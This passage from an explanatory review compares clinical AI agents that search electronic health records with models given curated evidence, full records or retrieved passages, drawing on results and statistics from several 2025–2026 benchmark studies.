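| Compare a value with a threshold and act | 32% | 38% |

The models' lookup scores were 42.5% and 54.5% before Mantravadi and colleagues added an instruction to sort by date, and perfect afterward. ART uses the test software of MedAgentBench, an earlier benchmark of short tasks in a simulated record system. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best general model in its comparison completed 93.7% of MedAgentBench tasks, and a specialized medical model completed 94.0%. The weak aggregation results in ART are therefore poor evidence about current models, but the effect of the added instruction still shows how much scores can depend on the prompt.

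### What training changed in the searches

Wu and colleagues created ClinSeek-35B-A3B by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on another model's searches. They had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 3,000 AgentEHR-Bench training questions, discarded searches that were too long or ended without an answer, and trained the smaller model on 2,628 of the rest. It learned to reproduce GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, tool calls and answers. None of the test questions were in the training data.

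They then compared 500 searches by the original model with 500 by the trained one:

| Behavior | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available tables read | 36% | 72% |
| Share of later data requests that look for specific values | 13% | 36% |
| Questions with a complex SQL query | 0.8% | 53% |
| Questions in which the agent reads imaging or discharge notes | 12% | 74% |
| Data requests before the first label lookup | 4.4 | 15.7 |

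Before training, 80% of the model's SQL queries simply selected every column of a table. After training, it often surveyed the record first, then joined tables to get details of the current admission. It also read much more of the patient's data before consulting the list of permitted answers.

Precision rose from 18.6 to 32.4 and recall from 31.1 to 53.3, so the higher F1 didn't come from just listing more answers. The new habits probably contributed, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of anything else the model learned, such as which answers are common in this benchmark. The model may also have learned to make redundant calls, which Wu and colleagues note can occur in the teacher's searches.

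### How tools curate the evidence

An agent that searches a raw record still depends on choices made by the benchmark's designers. The most basic is to give it the patient's identifier, which a doctor doesn't have when an unconscious patient arrives without papers. In MIMIC-IV, the identifier narrows about 900 million structured rows, by Scale AI's count, to one person's chart.

In the clinical benchmark from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, agents get "patient-scoped tools, not raw data". Clinicians have verified these tools, which return items such as laboratory results, medications and notes. Agents can fall back on SQL within limits, and the software logs those queries separately. The tools remove much of the difficulty of finding the right table, including the error in the ostomy case.

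The database schema, which lists the tables and columns and shows how they fit together, can also help an agent. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), the agent receives the schema with the question, while ClinSeekAgent has to request it. Knorr and colleagues' retrieval tool gives more help with medications. When an agent requests them, the tool follows the links from the patient's orders and fetches the drug entries, but the agent still has to match the entries to the orders.

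Instructions can also supply part of the search method, as when Mantravadi and colleagues told their models to sort by date. The difference between curated input and self-retrieval is therefore better understood as a matter of degree. An agent with a tool called "latest potassium result" has almost no searching to do, while one with only SQL has to work out which tables, codes and time filters to use.

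### Coverage and accuracy

A simple formula applies to both conditions. Let c be coverage, the share of questions for which the deciding evidence reaches the model. Let a be the model's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then:

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

The formula treats evidence as either present or absent, although a model may receive only part of it. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model found the evidence, because b is rarely zero. In one of Lee and colleagues' single-round setups, o4-mini retrieved none of the entries needed for medication questions but still answered 10% of those questions correctly. On yes-or-no questions, b can be far higher, particularly if one answer is much more common.

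The formula can be rewritten as b + c × (a − b), so extra coverage helps only if a is greater than b. It may not be when the correct answer is that the record doesn't contain enough information. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of FHIR agents with matched patient charts, guidance raised the agents' strict success rate but made them agree less often with the label "insufficient evidence". The paper concludes that failed retrieval can hide errors of interpretation. An agent that finds nothing may answer "insufficient evidence" and be right by accident, whereas one that finds the relevant entries may misread them.

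Suppose b is 0.40 in both conditions, a package contains the deciding evidence for 80% of questions, and an agent finds it for 90%. Suppose also that the agent uses the evidence slightly less well, perhaps because irrelevant results surround it.

| Condition | c | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated input | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 |
| Self-retrieval | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.76 |

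The scores are equal even though the agent finds the evidence more often, because it uses the evidence less well. If a were 0.75 for the agent, its accuracy would fall to 0.715, below the package's. Raising either coverage to 0.95 or a to about 0.82, with the other unchanged, would increase the agent's accuracy to 0.78. Readers therefore can't infer the cause of a difference between the two conditions from its sign or size.

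## The same questions with curated and self-retrieved evidence

Wu and colleagues built ClinSeek-Bench to measure this difference. A model answers each of its 2,789 questions twice, once from an evidence package and once by searching the record. In the October 2026 version of the study, the two strongest models scored about two points higher out of 100 when they searched. Three other models had mixed results.

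### How the two conditions differ

Wu and colleagues divide EHR-Bench into 45 subtasks and drew 40 questions at random from each to get the 1,800 text questions. Eighteen subtasks are yes-or-no risk predictions, such as whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 72 hours. The other 27 are predictions of what comes next in the record, such as the next drugs, laboratory tests or type of order. The 989 multimodal questions, which use both chest X-rays and the record, come from EHRXQA and MedMod.

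Under curated input, the prompt for a text question contains EHR-Bench's 24-hour window. A multimodal prompt contains what the original designers selected, including up to four X-rays and the text of the linked radiology report. Under self-retrieval, Wu and colleagues removed all of this, leaving only the patient identifier, the prediction time, the identifiers of any linked X-rays and the search tools.

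For text questions, the prediction time is the time of the last event in the original package. Both conditions also draw on the same filtered record, so an agent could recover most of a text package by requesting the last 24 hours of every table. An agent that does worse than it did with the package probably missed something in that period or gave too much weight to something older.

The same code scores both answers, and each model uses the same reasoning setting in both conditions. But the limit of 8,192 output tokens applies to each model call, and an agent makes roughly 5 to 10 calls per question, so it can reason more in total. It can also look up the official labels, so some of its gains on text questions could come from better wording rather than better evidence.

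### Overall scores

The table shows average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Wu and colleagues calculated most of the differences before rounding, so some don't exactly match the scores beside them.

| Model | Text, curated | Text, self-retrieval | Difference | Multimodal, curated | Multimodal, self-retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.7 | 63.9 | +2.2 | 66.5 | 68.8 | +2.3 |
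| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8 | 59.3 | +1.6 | 60.0 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.3 | 56.6 | −1.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 | +5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.0 | 51.7 | +0.7 | not tested | not tested | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.6 | 49.9 | −0.7 | 55.7 | 57.8 | +2.0 |

All four gains for Opus 5 and Sol are statistically significant. Among the other three models, only Opus 4.6's multimodal gain is significant. In both conditions, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 often used up their output limit before answering, so Wu and colleagues added a final round that asked these two models to answer from what they already had.

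Wu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger agentic ability benefit more from searching, but the evidence is thin. Opus 4.6 had both the largest gain on multimodal questions and the largest loss on text questions. It also scored higher than Opus 5 (33.2 to 31.6) on AgentEHR-Bench, where every model has to search, so scores there don't predict which of the two gains from searching on ClinSeek-Bench text questions.

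The condition can also affect which model scores higher. On text questions, Opus 4.6 was half a point ahead of Sol with the package but 2.7 points behind when both searched. Searching lowered Opus 4.6's text score by 1.7 points but raised Opus 5's by 2.2, so results for one model may not hold for its successor.

### Could the gains be chance?

Wu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. For each question, they subtracted the model's F1 under curated input from its F1 under self-retrieval. For example, a model that scored 0.67 under self-retrieval and 0.40 under curated input would have a difference of +0.27. The overall gain is the average of these differences.

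The bootstrap estimates how much that average depends on which questions are in the benchmark. A program draws 1,800 questions at random from the 1,800 text questions, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It averages their differences and repeats the procedure 4,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages forms the 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky selection of questions.

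Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some questions are much harder than others. A hard question tends to lower the score in both conditions, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect.

Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Wu and colleagues ran Sol five times in each condition on both sets of questions. Self-retrieval scored higher overall every time.

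| Questions | Curated input, average | Self-retrieval, average | Gain in each run | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.4 | 59.4 | 1.6, 2.0, 2.2, 2.0, 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| Multimodal | 59.7 | 62.4 | 2.5, 3.3, 2.7, 2.6, 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 4.0 |

The main results use the first run, which had the smallest text gain of the five. The text gain varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but its interval extends 1.1 points either way. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the questions rather than from variation between Sol's runs. Narrowing the interval much would require new questions rather than more runs of the same ones.

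Searching made Sol slightly less consistent. Its F1 was identical in all five runs for 80.9% of text questions when it searched and 84.5% when it had the package. The multimodal scores have another source of noise, because a language model judges the answers to questions with a single correct label. When Wu and colleagues had it judge an unchanged run again, the overall score moved by about 0.4 points, which is too little to account for a gain of more than two points.

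Wu and colleagues repeated only Sol's runs, because of cost. The other models have one run in each condition, so their smaller differences deserve more caution. Opus 4.6's loss of 1.7 on the text questions may well be real, though. In that model's results, they marked significance only for gains, but a gain of 1.6 in a single run on the same questions was enough to exclude zero for Sol.

### Risk forecasts and next events

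Opus 5 and Sol made most of their text gains on questions about the next event, which the table separates from the risk forecasts. Their next-event scores can be calculated from the published overall and risk scores, since 720 of the 1,800 questions are about risk.

| Model | Risk, curated | Risk, self-retrieval | Next event, curated | Next event, self-retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
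| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.2 | 79.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Searching did little to improve the Claude models' risk forecasts. Wu and colleagues suggest that these scores are already close to their ceiling. The results fit that explanation, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 started lower and each gained more than three points, leaving all five models between 79.0 and 81.7. A ceiling well below 100 is plausible, since even a perfect search can't show for certain what will happen to a patient.

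The next-event questions are harder. Searching helped the two strongest models on them and hurt the other three. A case on Wu and colleagues' project page suggests one reason searching can hurt. An agent collected a lot of loosely related evidence and overlooked a simple pattern in the latest rows of one table. The curated prompt presented those rows directly, and the model answered correctly.

### Results for single categories

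Wu and colleagues also sort the text questions into 13 categories and the multimodal ones into 6. Some of the changes within these are much larger than the overall gains, but the categories are small. The interval for Sol's text gain gives a rough idea of how uncertain they are. It extends 1.1 points either way with 1,800 questions, and uncertainty grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size:

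margin for n questions ≈ 1.1 × √(1,800 / n)

For a category of 40 questions, the margin is 1.1 × √45, or about 7.4 points either way. The calculation assumes that differences vary as much within a category as across the benchmark. It also starts from an average of five runs, so the margin for a single run is probably somewhat wider.

| Category | Questions | Approximate margin | Opus 5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
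| Next medications | 320 | ±2.6 | +5.1 | +2.4 |
| Next diagnoses | 160 | ±3.7 | +8.3 | +3.0 |
| Next laboratory and microbiology tests | 80 | ±5.2 | −8 to −9 | +11.2 |
| Type of next order | 40 | ±7.4 | +13.3 | +5.8 |

Opus 5 gained the most on orders, at 13.3 points, but that is only about five questions out of 40. Wu and colleagues point out that its largest losses, of 8 to 9 points, are in three very small categories. The orders category is just as small, so the same caution applies to its gain.

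The two models' results also differ. Opus 5's three large losses were on questions about the next imaging examination, the table in which the next event appears, and laboratory and microbiology tests. Sol gained 11.2 points on the same 80 laboratory and microbiology questions. If searching generally helped or hurt test prediction, both models' scores would probably have moved in the same direction.

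Two models and 19 categories give 38 comparisons, so about two would fall outside a 95% margin by chance even if searching had no effect. Self-retrieval scored higher in 23 of the 38 (13 of 19 for Sol and 10 of 19 for Opus 5). Opus 5's gains on diagnoses and on vital signs and other measurements (+11.5 on 160 questions) are better supported than its gain on orders, because they come from larger categories and are about two to three times the estimated margin.

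The clearest result is for the 120 phenotype questions, where the model has to list a patient's acute and chronic conditions during an intensive care stay. The multimodal interval implies a margin of about 3.6 points. Opus 5 gained 10.5 points, Sol gained 15.8, and Opus 4.6 went from 17.2 to 46.8, while Kimi K2.6 gained only 3.9.

These questions make up 12% of the set but contribute about 1.9 points of Sol's 2.5-point multimodal gain and 1.3 points of Opus 5's 2.3-point gain. Wu and colleagues describe the gains as broad rather than driven by a single task, which is hard to reconcile with Sol's multimodal results. One likely reason for the phenotype gains is that an agent can search old notes and drug lists, where a chronic condition may appear, while the MedMod package contains mainly measurements and an X-ray.

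### One hospital, recorded actions and the authors' own agent

All the questions use MIMIC-IV, so the two-point gain was measured only on records from one Boston hospital. An agent might gain less where tables have less helpful names, or more where the important information is spread over a longer history. More questions from the same dataset would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how large the gain is at other hospitals.

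As in AgentEHR-Bench, the label for each of the 1,080 next-event questions is whatever happened next, so if a doctor repeats a blood test out of habit, a model that proposes a more useful test gets no credit.

Self-retrieval may help with this kind of prediction by showing the hospital's usual practice, as it did for the patient awaiting transfer to another unit. Looking for precedents is a sensible use of the record, but a higher score gained this way doesn't show that the agent makes better medical decisions.

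Wu and colleagues also designed the agent they tested and prepared the curated prompts they compared it with. The difference was only two points, so modest choices in designing either could affect the result. In May 2026, they reported that searching raised Opus 4.6's text score from 60.0 to 63.2, but in the October version, searching lowered it from 58.3 to 56.6. They plan to release the raw outputs, which would let others recompute the scores, but an independent test would also need its own agent and prompts.

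### Other groups' comparisons

Several other groups have compared letting a model search the record with giving it the evidence in a prompt, though most put a long stretch of the record in the prompt instead of a small evidence package. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at a hospital in Munich. The agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the expert answers 79.6% of the time. The same model scored 75.8% when given as much of the record as would fit in the prompt.

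The answers in that study have a firmer basis than next-event labels because two cancer specialists read each chart independently and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. But this was another test of a system by its own developers, and much of the system's advantage came from a library of written instructions for different types of question. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6%.

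Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, found the opposite for two Claude models. They asked 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients and counted how many facts from the reference answer each response included. Claude Opus 4.7 included 78% of the facts when its prompt was filled with recent notes. Its score was 8 points lower when it searched for evidence itself, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 4 points lower.

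Those prompts were very long, averaging nearly 480,000 tokens. For half the questions, even the oldest supporting fact was within about 38,000 tokens of the end of the record, so the prompt usually contained everything the model needed. Searching could add little and might miss a needed fact. The effect of searching also depends on the task. For all three models that Park and colleagues tested, searching gave better results than a supplied chart on diagnosis but worse results on summaries.

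*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) did use small evidence packages, and its result is very different from Wu and colleagues'. It has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 976 pregnancies, with answers based on textbooks and clinical guidelines. The package for each question contains only the facts that support the answer. Three Qwen3.5 models averaged about 75% accuracy with these packages and 64.2% when they searched the patient's history, a loss of roughly 11 points.

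Much of the contrast comes from how the packages were selected. Xiang and colleagues selected evidence based on the answer, so their packages should contain the deciding evidence for nearly every question and almost nothing irrelevant. In the coverage formula, c is close to 1 and a is about 0.75. An agent can't improve on that coverage, and it also has to deal with irrelevant results. EHR-Bench selects events by time, regardless of the answer, so an agent may find evidence that the package lacks.

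The choice of models probably contributed too. The largest of the three was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which searched poorly until Wu and colleagues trained it. A stronger agent might lose fewer than 11 points when it retrieves its own evidence instead of using the same packages, but finding more evidence than they contain would do little to raise its score above what it gets with them.

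## Separating record access, repeated search and the agent loop

An agent with search tools differs from a model given an evidence package in more than who selects the evidence. The agent can reach the whole record, while a package usually covers only part of it. The agent can also use one result to decide what to look up next. And it works in a loop of tool calls, which gives it more room to reason but also means it can run out of budget or fail to submit an answer.

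These differences can offset each other. If access to the whole record raised the score by five points and the loop lowered it by three, the agent would score two points higher, but it would be better to put the whole record in the prompt without the agent. To separate these effects, researchers have to add conditions that change fewer things at once.

### Four conditions on ClinSeek-Bench

Wu and colleagues added two conditions to curated input and self-retrieval. With full-record input, the prompt contains everything in the record from before the prediction time, or as much as fits, and the model has no tools. With single-pass retrieval, the model has the agent's tools and access to the whole record, but must issue all its searches in one turn and answer from the results.

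| Condition | Model calls | Opus 5, text | Sol, text | Opus 5, multimodal | Sol, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated input | 1 | 61.7 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Full-record input | 1 | 62.6 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| Single-pass retrieval | 2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Self-retrieval | 5–10 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 62.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent's gains come from repeated search rather than from access to more of the record. Opus 5's scores fit this conclusion fairly well. Putting the full record in its prompt added 0.8 points on text questions and 0.1 on multimodal ones, while self-retrieval added 2.2 and 2.3.

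Sol's text scores don't fit this pattern. Full-record input raised its score by 1.9 points to 59.6, and self-retrieval raised it by 1.6 points to 59.3. The 0.3-point difference is too small to show that full-record input was better, but nothing in these scores suggests that repeated search helped beyond giving the model access to more of the record.

On multimodal questions, self-retrieval beat full-record input by 2.2 points for Opus 5 and 2.3 for Sol, and both differences were statistically significant. But the agent also had tools for classifying X-rays and drafting reports, which the model given the full record lacked. Sol scored 0.9 points higher with single-pass retrieval, which includes those tools, than with full-record input. It scored another 1.4 points higher with self-retrieval, but that difference was not significant.

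Wu and colleagues' main evidence for repeated search is the difference between single-pass retrieval and self-retrieval, which was 5.4 points for Opus 5 on text questions. That is more than twice the agent's advantage over the package, because Opus 5 did worse with single-pass retrieval than with the package. A model limited to a single pass can't follow up a clue, such as the pending CT order in the brain bleed case. It presumably also has to write its queries before it has seen the names of the tables and columns, and it can't repair a query that fails. It also has less room to reason, with two calls instead of 5 to 10. The 5.4-point difference combines the effects of all these limits, and only the first is about following evidence from one finding to the next.

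The experiment also lacks an agent that can search repeatedly but only within the package's 24 hours, which would test the claim directly. If this agent did as well as one with the whole record, repeated search would be enough to explain the gain, but if it did no better than a model given the package, the gain would also depend on wider access.

### Longer records, larger gains

Results by record length partly make up for the missing condition. If repeated search helped regardless of record length, it should also help with short records. The table shows self-retrieval's lead over each alternative on text questions, in F1 points.

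| Record length in tokens | Questions | Opus 5, over curated | Opus 5, over full-record | Sol, over curated | Sol, over full-record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 467 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| 30,000 to 83,000 | 381 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 83,000 to 250,000 | 432 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Over 250,000 | 520 | +4.6 | +2.1 | +5.3 | +1.3 |

Both gains over curated input in the bottom row are statistically significant. Weighted by number of questions, the longest records account for about 1.5 points of Sol's 1.6-point overall gain and 1.3 points of Opus 5's 2.2-point gain. On next-event questions, the gains for these records were larger, at 8.5 points for Opus 5 and 6.9 for Sol.

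The table also shows that wider access raises scores without any searching. For the longest records, Sol's self-retrieval score was 5.3 points above its curated-input score and 1.3 above its full-record score, so full-record input alone added 4.0 points. For Opus 5, it added 2.5 of the 4.6 points. Showing the model more of the record could therefore provide more than half of the agent's advantage for patients with long histories. These shares are approximate, since each group had about 500 questions and the margin of error is roughly two points either way, but they do not support the claim that wider access contributes little.

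Full-record input achieved this even though the record was too long for the 100,000-token prompt on 952 of the 1,800 questions. Those records lost their oldest entries, which made up most of each record. On the other 848 questions, where the model received the full record, self-retrieval was 0.7 points better for Opus 5 and 1.3 points worse for Sol. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so there is little sign that these two models benefit from searching a record that fits in the prompt.

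A longer prompt might narrow the agent's lead on the other 952. The length limit was a choice, since Cahoon and colleagues used prompts nearly five times as long. But a model can also overlook a line in its prompt. In the case about a patient's next hospital unit, the row describing the similar visit was about a quarter of the way through the full record, but Sol took its answer from near the end.

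### A hospital built from exam questions

None of Wu and colleagues' conditions gives an agent the evidence at the start, so their results can't isolate how much the agent loop itself lowers performance. Park and colleagues included such a condition in Synthetic Hospital, the collection of charts they made from exam vignettes.

The patient records come from a pool of 7,003 exam questions. A language model, Kimi 2.5, extracted the diagnoses and findings from each question, and software matched these to standard medical codes. A program then grouped the questions into patients. Two questions could belong to the same patient if the people described had the same sex, similar ages and no conflicting history of smoking or drinking, and each new question had to share a diagnosis with one already in the group. This produced 1,268 patients with 5,602 encounters. Kimi 2.5 then gave each patient a background,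 put the encounters in order and rewrote parts of the later notes to mention earlier visits.

Park and colleagues fixed the diagnoses before the model wrote this text, so the answer key doesn't depend on what the chart mentions. Ten physicians looked at five of these charts and five reformatted real ones, and could tell which were which only 53% of the time, though ten charts are a small sample.

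For the agent experiment, they tested GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout on the same 100 patients in three conditions:

- **Supplied chart, single answer.** The prompt contains the relevant chart, and the model answers immediately.
- **Supplied chart, agent.** The model gets the same chart but works in a loop, with 13 tools and up to 40 actions.
- **Self-retrieval.** The model gets only a patient identifier, with the same tools and budget.

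Two subtractions then separate the cost of the loop from the effect of finding the evidence:

loop effect = supplied chart, agent − supplied chart, single answer

self-retrieval effect = self-retrieval − supplied chart, agent

On patient diagnosis, where the model lists a patient's diagnoses across all encounters, GPT 5.3 scored 0.705, 0.661 and 0.841 in the three conditions. The loop effect is 0.661 − 0.705 = −0.044, and the self-retrieval effect is 0.841 − 0.661 = +0.180. The searching agent therefore scored 0.136 higher than the model that only read the chart.

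On summaries of the patient's history, the same model's score fell from 0.342 to 0.196 when it worked in an agent loop with the chart provided, and to 0.142 when it had to retrieve the evidence itself. The loop effect is −0.146 and the self-retrieval effect is −0.054, for a total loss of 0.200. Nearly three quarters of that loss appeared while the agent was still given the chart, so most of it can't be due to failed searches.

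The other two tasks were ranking the chart sections most relevant to the diagnoses and inferring the clinical question behind a vague imaging order. The table gives the published effects, which can differ from the subtractions above by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Task | Effect | GPT 5.3 | Mistral Large | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient diagnosis | Loop | −0.043 | −0.042 | +0.240 |
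| | Self-retrieval | +0.180 | +0.183 | +0.099 |
| Summary | Loop | −0.146 | −0.074 | −0.140 |
| | Self-retrieval | −0.054 | −0.044 | −0.024 |
| Relevant sections | Loop | −0.158 | −0.166 | −0.187 |
| | Self-retrieval | +0.006 | +0.142 | −0.024 |
| Imaging question | Loop | −0.014 | −0.015 | −0.237 |
| | Self-retrieval | +0.016 | −0.005 | +0.039 |

On tasks other than diagnosis, the agent loop lowered every score, and having to find the evidence usually made little further difference. Park and colleagues suggest that long sessions overload the models, especially weaker ones. Sessions that ended without a usable answer averaged 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones.

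Those failed sessions scored zero, so the loop effect combines worse answers with missing ones. For failures alone to explain the drop in GPT 5.3's summary score from 0.342 to 0.196, about 43% of its sessions would have had to fail. Park and colleagues tested only one scaffold, and one that handled long sessions better might recover some of the loss. Prompt wording also affected scores in a pilot without agents, where adding structured medical hints raised GPT 5.3's summary score from 0.320 to 0.411.

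### Could the scoring favor agents on diagnosis?

The reference list for patient diagnosis contains only the correct answers to the original exam questions, an average of 3.6 per patient. Park and colleagues neither reward nor penalize a model for listing another condition that appears in the chart, such as high blood pressure. This is reasonable because the patient does have the condition, but it also lets a model copy every condition in the chart without penalty.

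Agents can easily copy earlier diagnoses from the charts. From the second encounter onward, the medical history in each note starts with a list of current problems that includes the correct diagnoses from all earlier encounters. Park and colleagues hid the assessment and plan sections of each note from the agents, but not this list, which is in a different section.

The patient with the hyperosmolar crisis shows what copying can achieve. His reference list has three diagnoses, weighted by severity: perforated appendicitis (2), the hyperosmolar crisis (2) and respiratory failure (3). By the rules for building notes, the problem list at his third encounter contains the first two, along with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Suppose a model copies this list and misses the respiratory failure, which is the reason for his current stay in intensive care:

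weighted recall = (2 + 2) / (2 + 2 + 3) ≈ 0.57

precision = 2/2 = 1.00

F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.57 / (1.00 + 0.57) ≈ 0.73

That is above GPT 5.3's average of 0.705 with a supplied chart. If high blood pressure and kidney disease counted as wrong answers, precision would be 0.50 and F1 0.53. Diabetes still wouldn't count as wrong, because the scoring compares only the first three characters of each diagnosis code, which are the same for diabetes and the hyperosmolar crisis.

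The rule is the same in all three conditions, so it favors agents only if they copy more. They might, since an agent can open just the latest history, where the problem list is hard to miss, while a model with a supplied chart sees the list among dozens of other sections. Llama 4 Scout's results make this more plausible. It had the lowest diagnosis score of the three models with a supplied chart (0.554) and the highest with self-retrieval (0.894). But with self-retrieval it also came last on each of the other three tasks, so it seems unlikely that searching made it the best diagnostician of the three.

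Park and colleagues explain this differently, saying that diagnosis requires evidence from many encounters while the other tasks depend on evidence in one place. But a good summary also draws on the whole history, since the reference summaries contain an average of 18.8 key findings from the patient's different encounters. The tasks differ more clearly in what the model has to produce. Diagnosis requires a few diagnoses that are mostly already listed, while a summary requires nearly 19 separate findings. Rerunning the three conditions without the problem lists would show how much of the +0.180 comes from searching.

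### Repeated search and written instructions in myeloma records

The myeloma study by Moll and colleagues used real charts and questions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions require one fact, such as whether a patient has had a stem cell transplant. The middle level requires information from several dates or documents. The hardest questions require applying a set of criteria, such as those for deciding whether a patient is eligible for a particular cell therapy.

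Besides the agent and full-record input, Moll and colleagues tested a program that turns the question into several searches, checks whether the passages it finds are sufficient and searches again if they aren't. The table shows each system's percentage agreement with the expert answers. All four systems used gpt-oss-120b.

| Questions | Full-record input | Repeated passage search | Agent | Agent without written instructions |
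|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 85.0 | 82.4 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Several dates or sources | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 77.9 |
| Several criteria | 55.7 | 55.4 | 65.1 | 53.3 |
| All | 75.8 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 76.6 |

Repeated passage search did no better than full-record input. The agent's advantage was largest on the hardest questions, but it depended on the library of written instructions, such as how to reconstruct a patient's treatments and which document to trust when two conflict. Without the library, the agent scored slightly lower than full-record input on those questions. Removing its planning step, its structured memory or its search filters lowered the overall score by at most 0.4 points. Moll and colleagues didn't give the instructions to the model with the full record, so it isn't clear whether the instructions would help without an agent.

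As in ClinSeek-Bench, the agent's lead was largest for the longest records. For the shorter 90%, the agent's scores did not differ significantly from those of either alternative. For the longest 10%, those over about 245,000 tokens, the agent scored 75.3%, compared with 63.9% for repeated passage search and 61.8% for full-record input. But this group has only 10 patients and 47 questions, and Moll and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. These records also exceeded the model's context window, so full-record input was again missing the oldest material.

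The choice of model made a large difference too:

| Model | Full-record input | Repeated passage search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.4 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 72.0 | 68.2 | 77.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-Next | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 81.3 | 82.4 | 81.6 |

Gemma-4-31B had the highest score in the table with repeated passage search. The models that did best with full-record input gained least from the agent, which is roughly the opposite of Wu and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models benefit more from searching. The written instructions may explain the contrast, since they supply medical procedures that a weaker model lacks, whereas ClinSeekAgent's model has to plan the search itself.

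In a smaller test on 89 questions about 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, the agent scored 84.9%, and full-record input scored 74.1%. The agent was slower, though, taking a median of 21 seconds per question in Munich, compared with 5 seconds for full-record input.

The agent's mistakes also tended to be more serious than doctors'. In one run, a senior specialist judged 57 of its 469 answers to be errors, and 33 of these could have changed a clinical decision. The doctors who wrote the reference answers had disagreed with each other on 64 questions, but only 12 of those disagreements were that serious.

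### Retrieved passages or long prompts

A program can also search the record once and put the best passages in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with prompts made up of the most recent notes. The three tasks, each with 200 stays at an American hospital, were to list the imaging procedures, reconstruct the dates of antibiotic treatment, and identify the main diagnoses.

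For each task, the researchers wrote one fixed query, such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" A program selected the 20, 40 or 60 passages closest to it in meaning, each 128 tokens long. The table shows results for o4-mini on a scale of 0 to 100. For imaging, dates that are off by one day still count as correct. The antibiotic score is the number of days that both the model's dates and the doctor's cover, divided by the number of days that either covers.

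| Task | 60 passages (about 8,000 tokens) | Recent notes, 8,000 tokens | Recent notes, 64,000 | Recent notes, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging procedures | 73.5 | 22.2 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| Antibiotic dates | 58.6 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| Main diagnoses | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

Retrieval helped a lot with imaging. Scans can happen on any day of a stay, but the last 8,000 tokens of notes cover only the end of it, and the word "CT" is easy to search for. Retrieval didn't help with diagnoses, probably because doctors restate the main ones so often that the latest notes usually contain them. More context can lower scores even when it fits in the model's context window. Doubling the prompt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered o4-mini's antibiotic score by about five points.

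For 22.4% of the antibiotics that Myers and colleagues checked, the notes didn't contain enough information for any method to get the drug and its dates right, most often because treatment had started at another hospital. Retrieval limited to 20 passages missed relevant information for 32% of the antibiotics checked.

The three models in that study are now old, but Cahoon and colleagues found much the same with nine newer ones in September 2026. When passages were selected by meaning, answers included at least as large a share of the reference facts as when prompts were filled with recent notes, with 69% fewer tokens on average. Cheaper models gained most, and the share rose by 18 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Agents that searched repeatedly did no better than this single automatic search.

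Comparisons of this kind usually change both the amount of text and its relevance. *EHR-RAG* (2026) controls for this with a baseline that samples evidence evenly from the record, regardless of the question. Every method uses the same model and context budget, so any advantage over that baseline must come from choosing better evidence rather than from the amount of text.

### When each evidence supply helps

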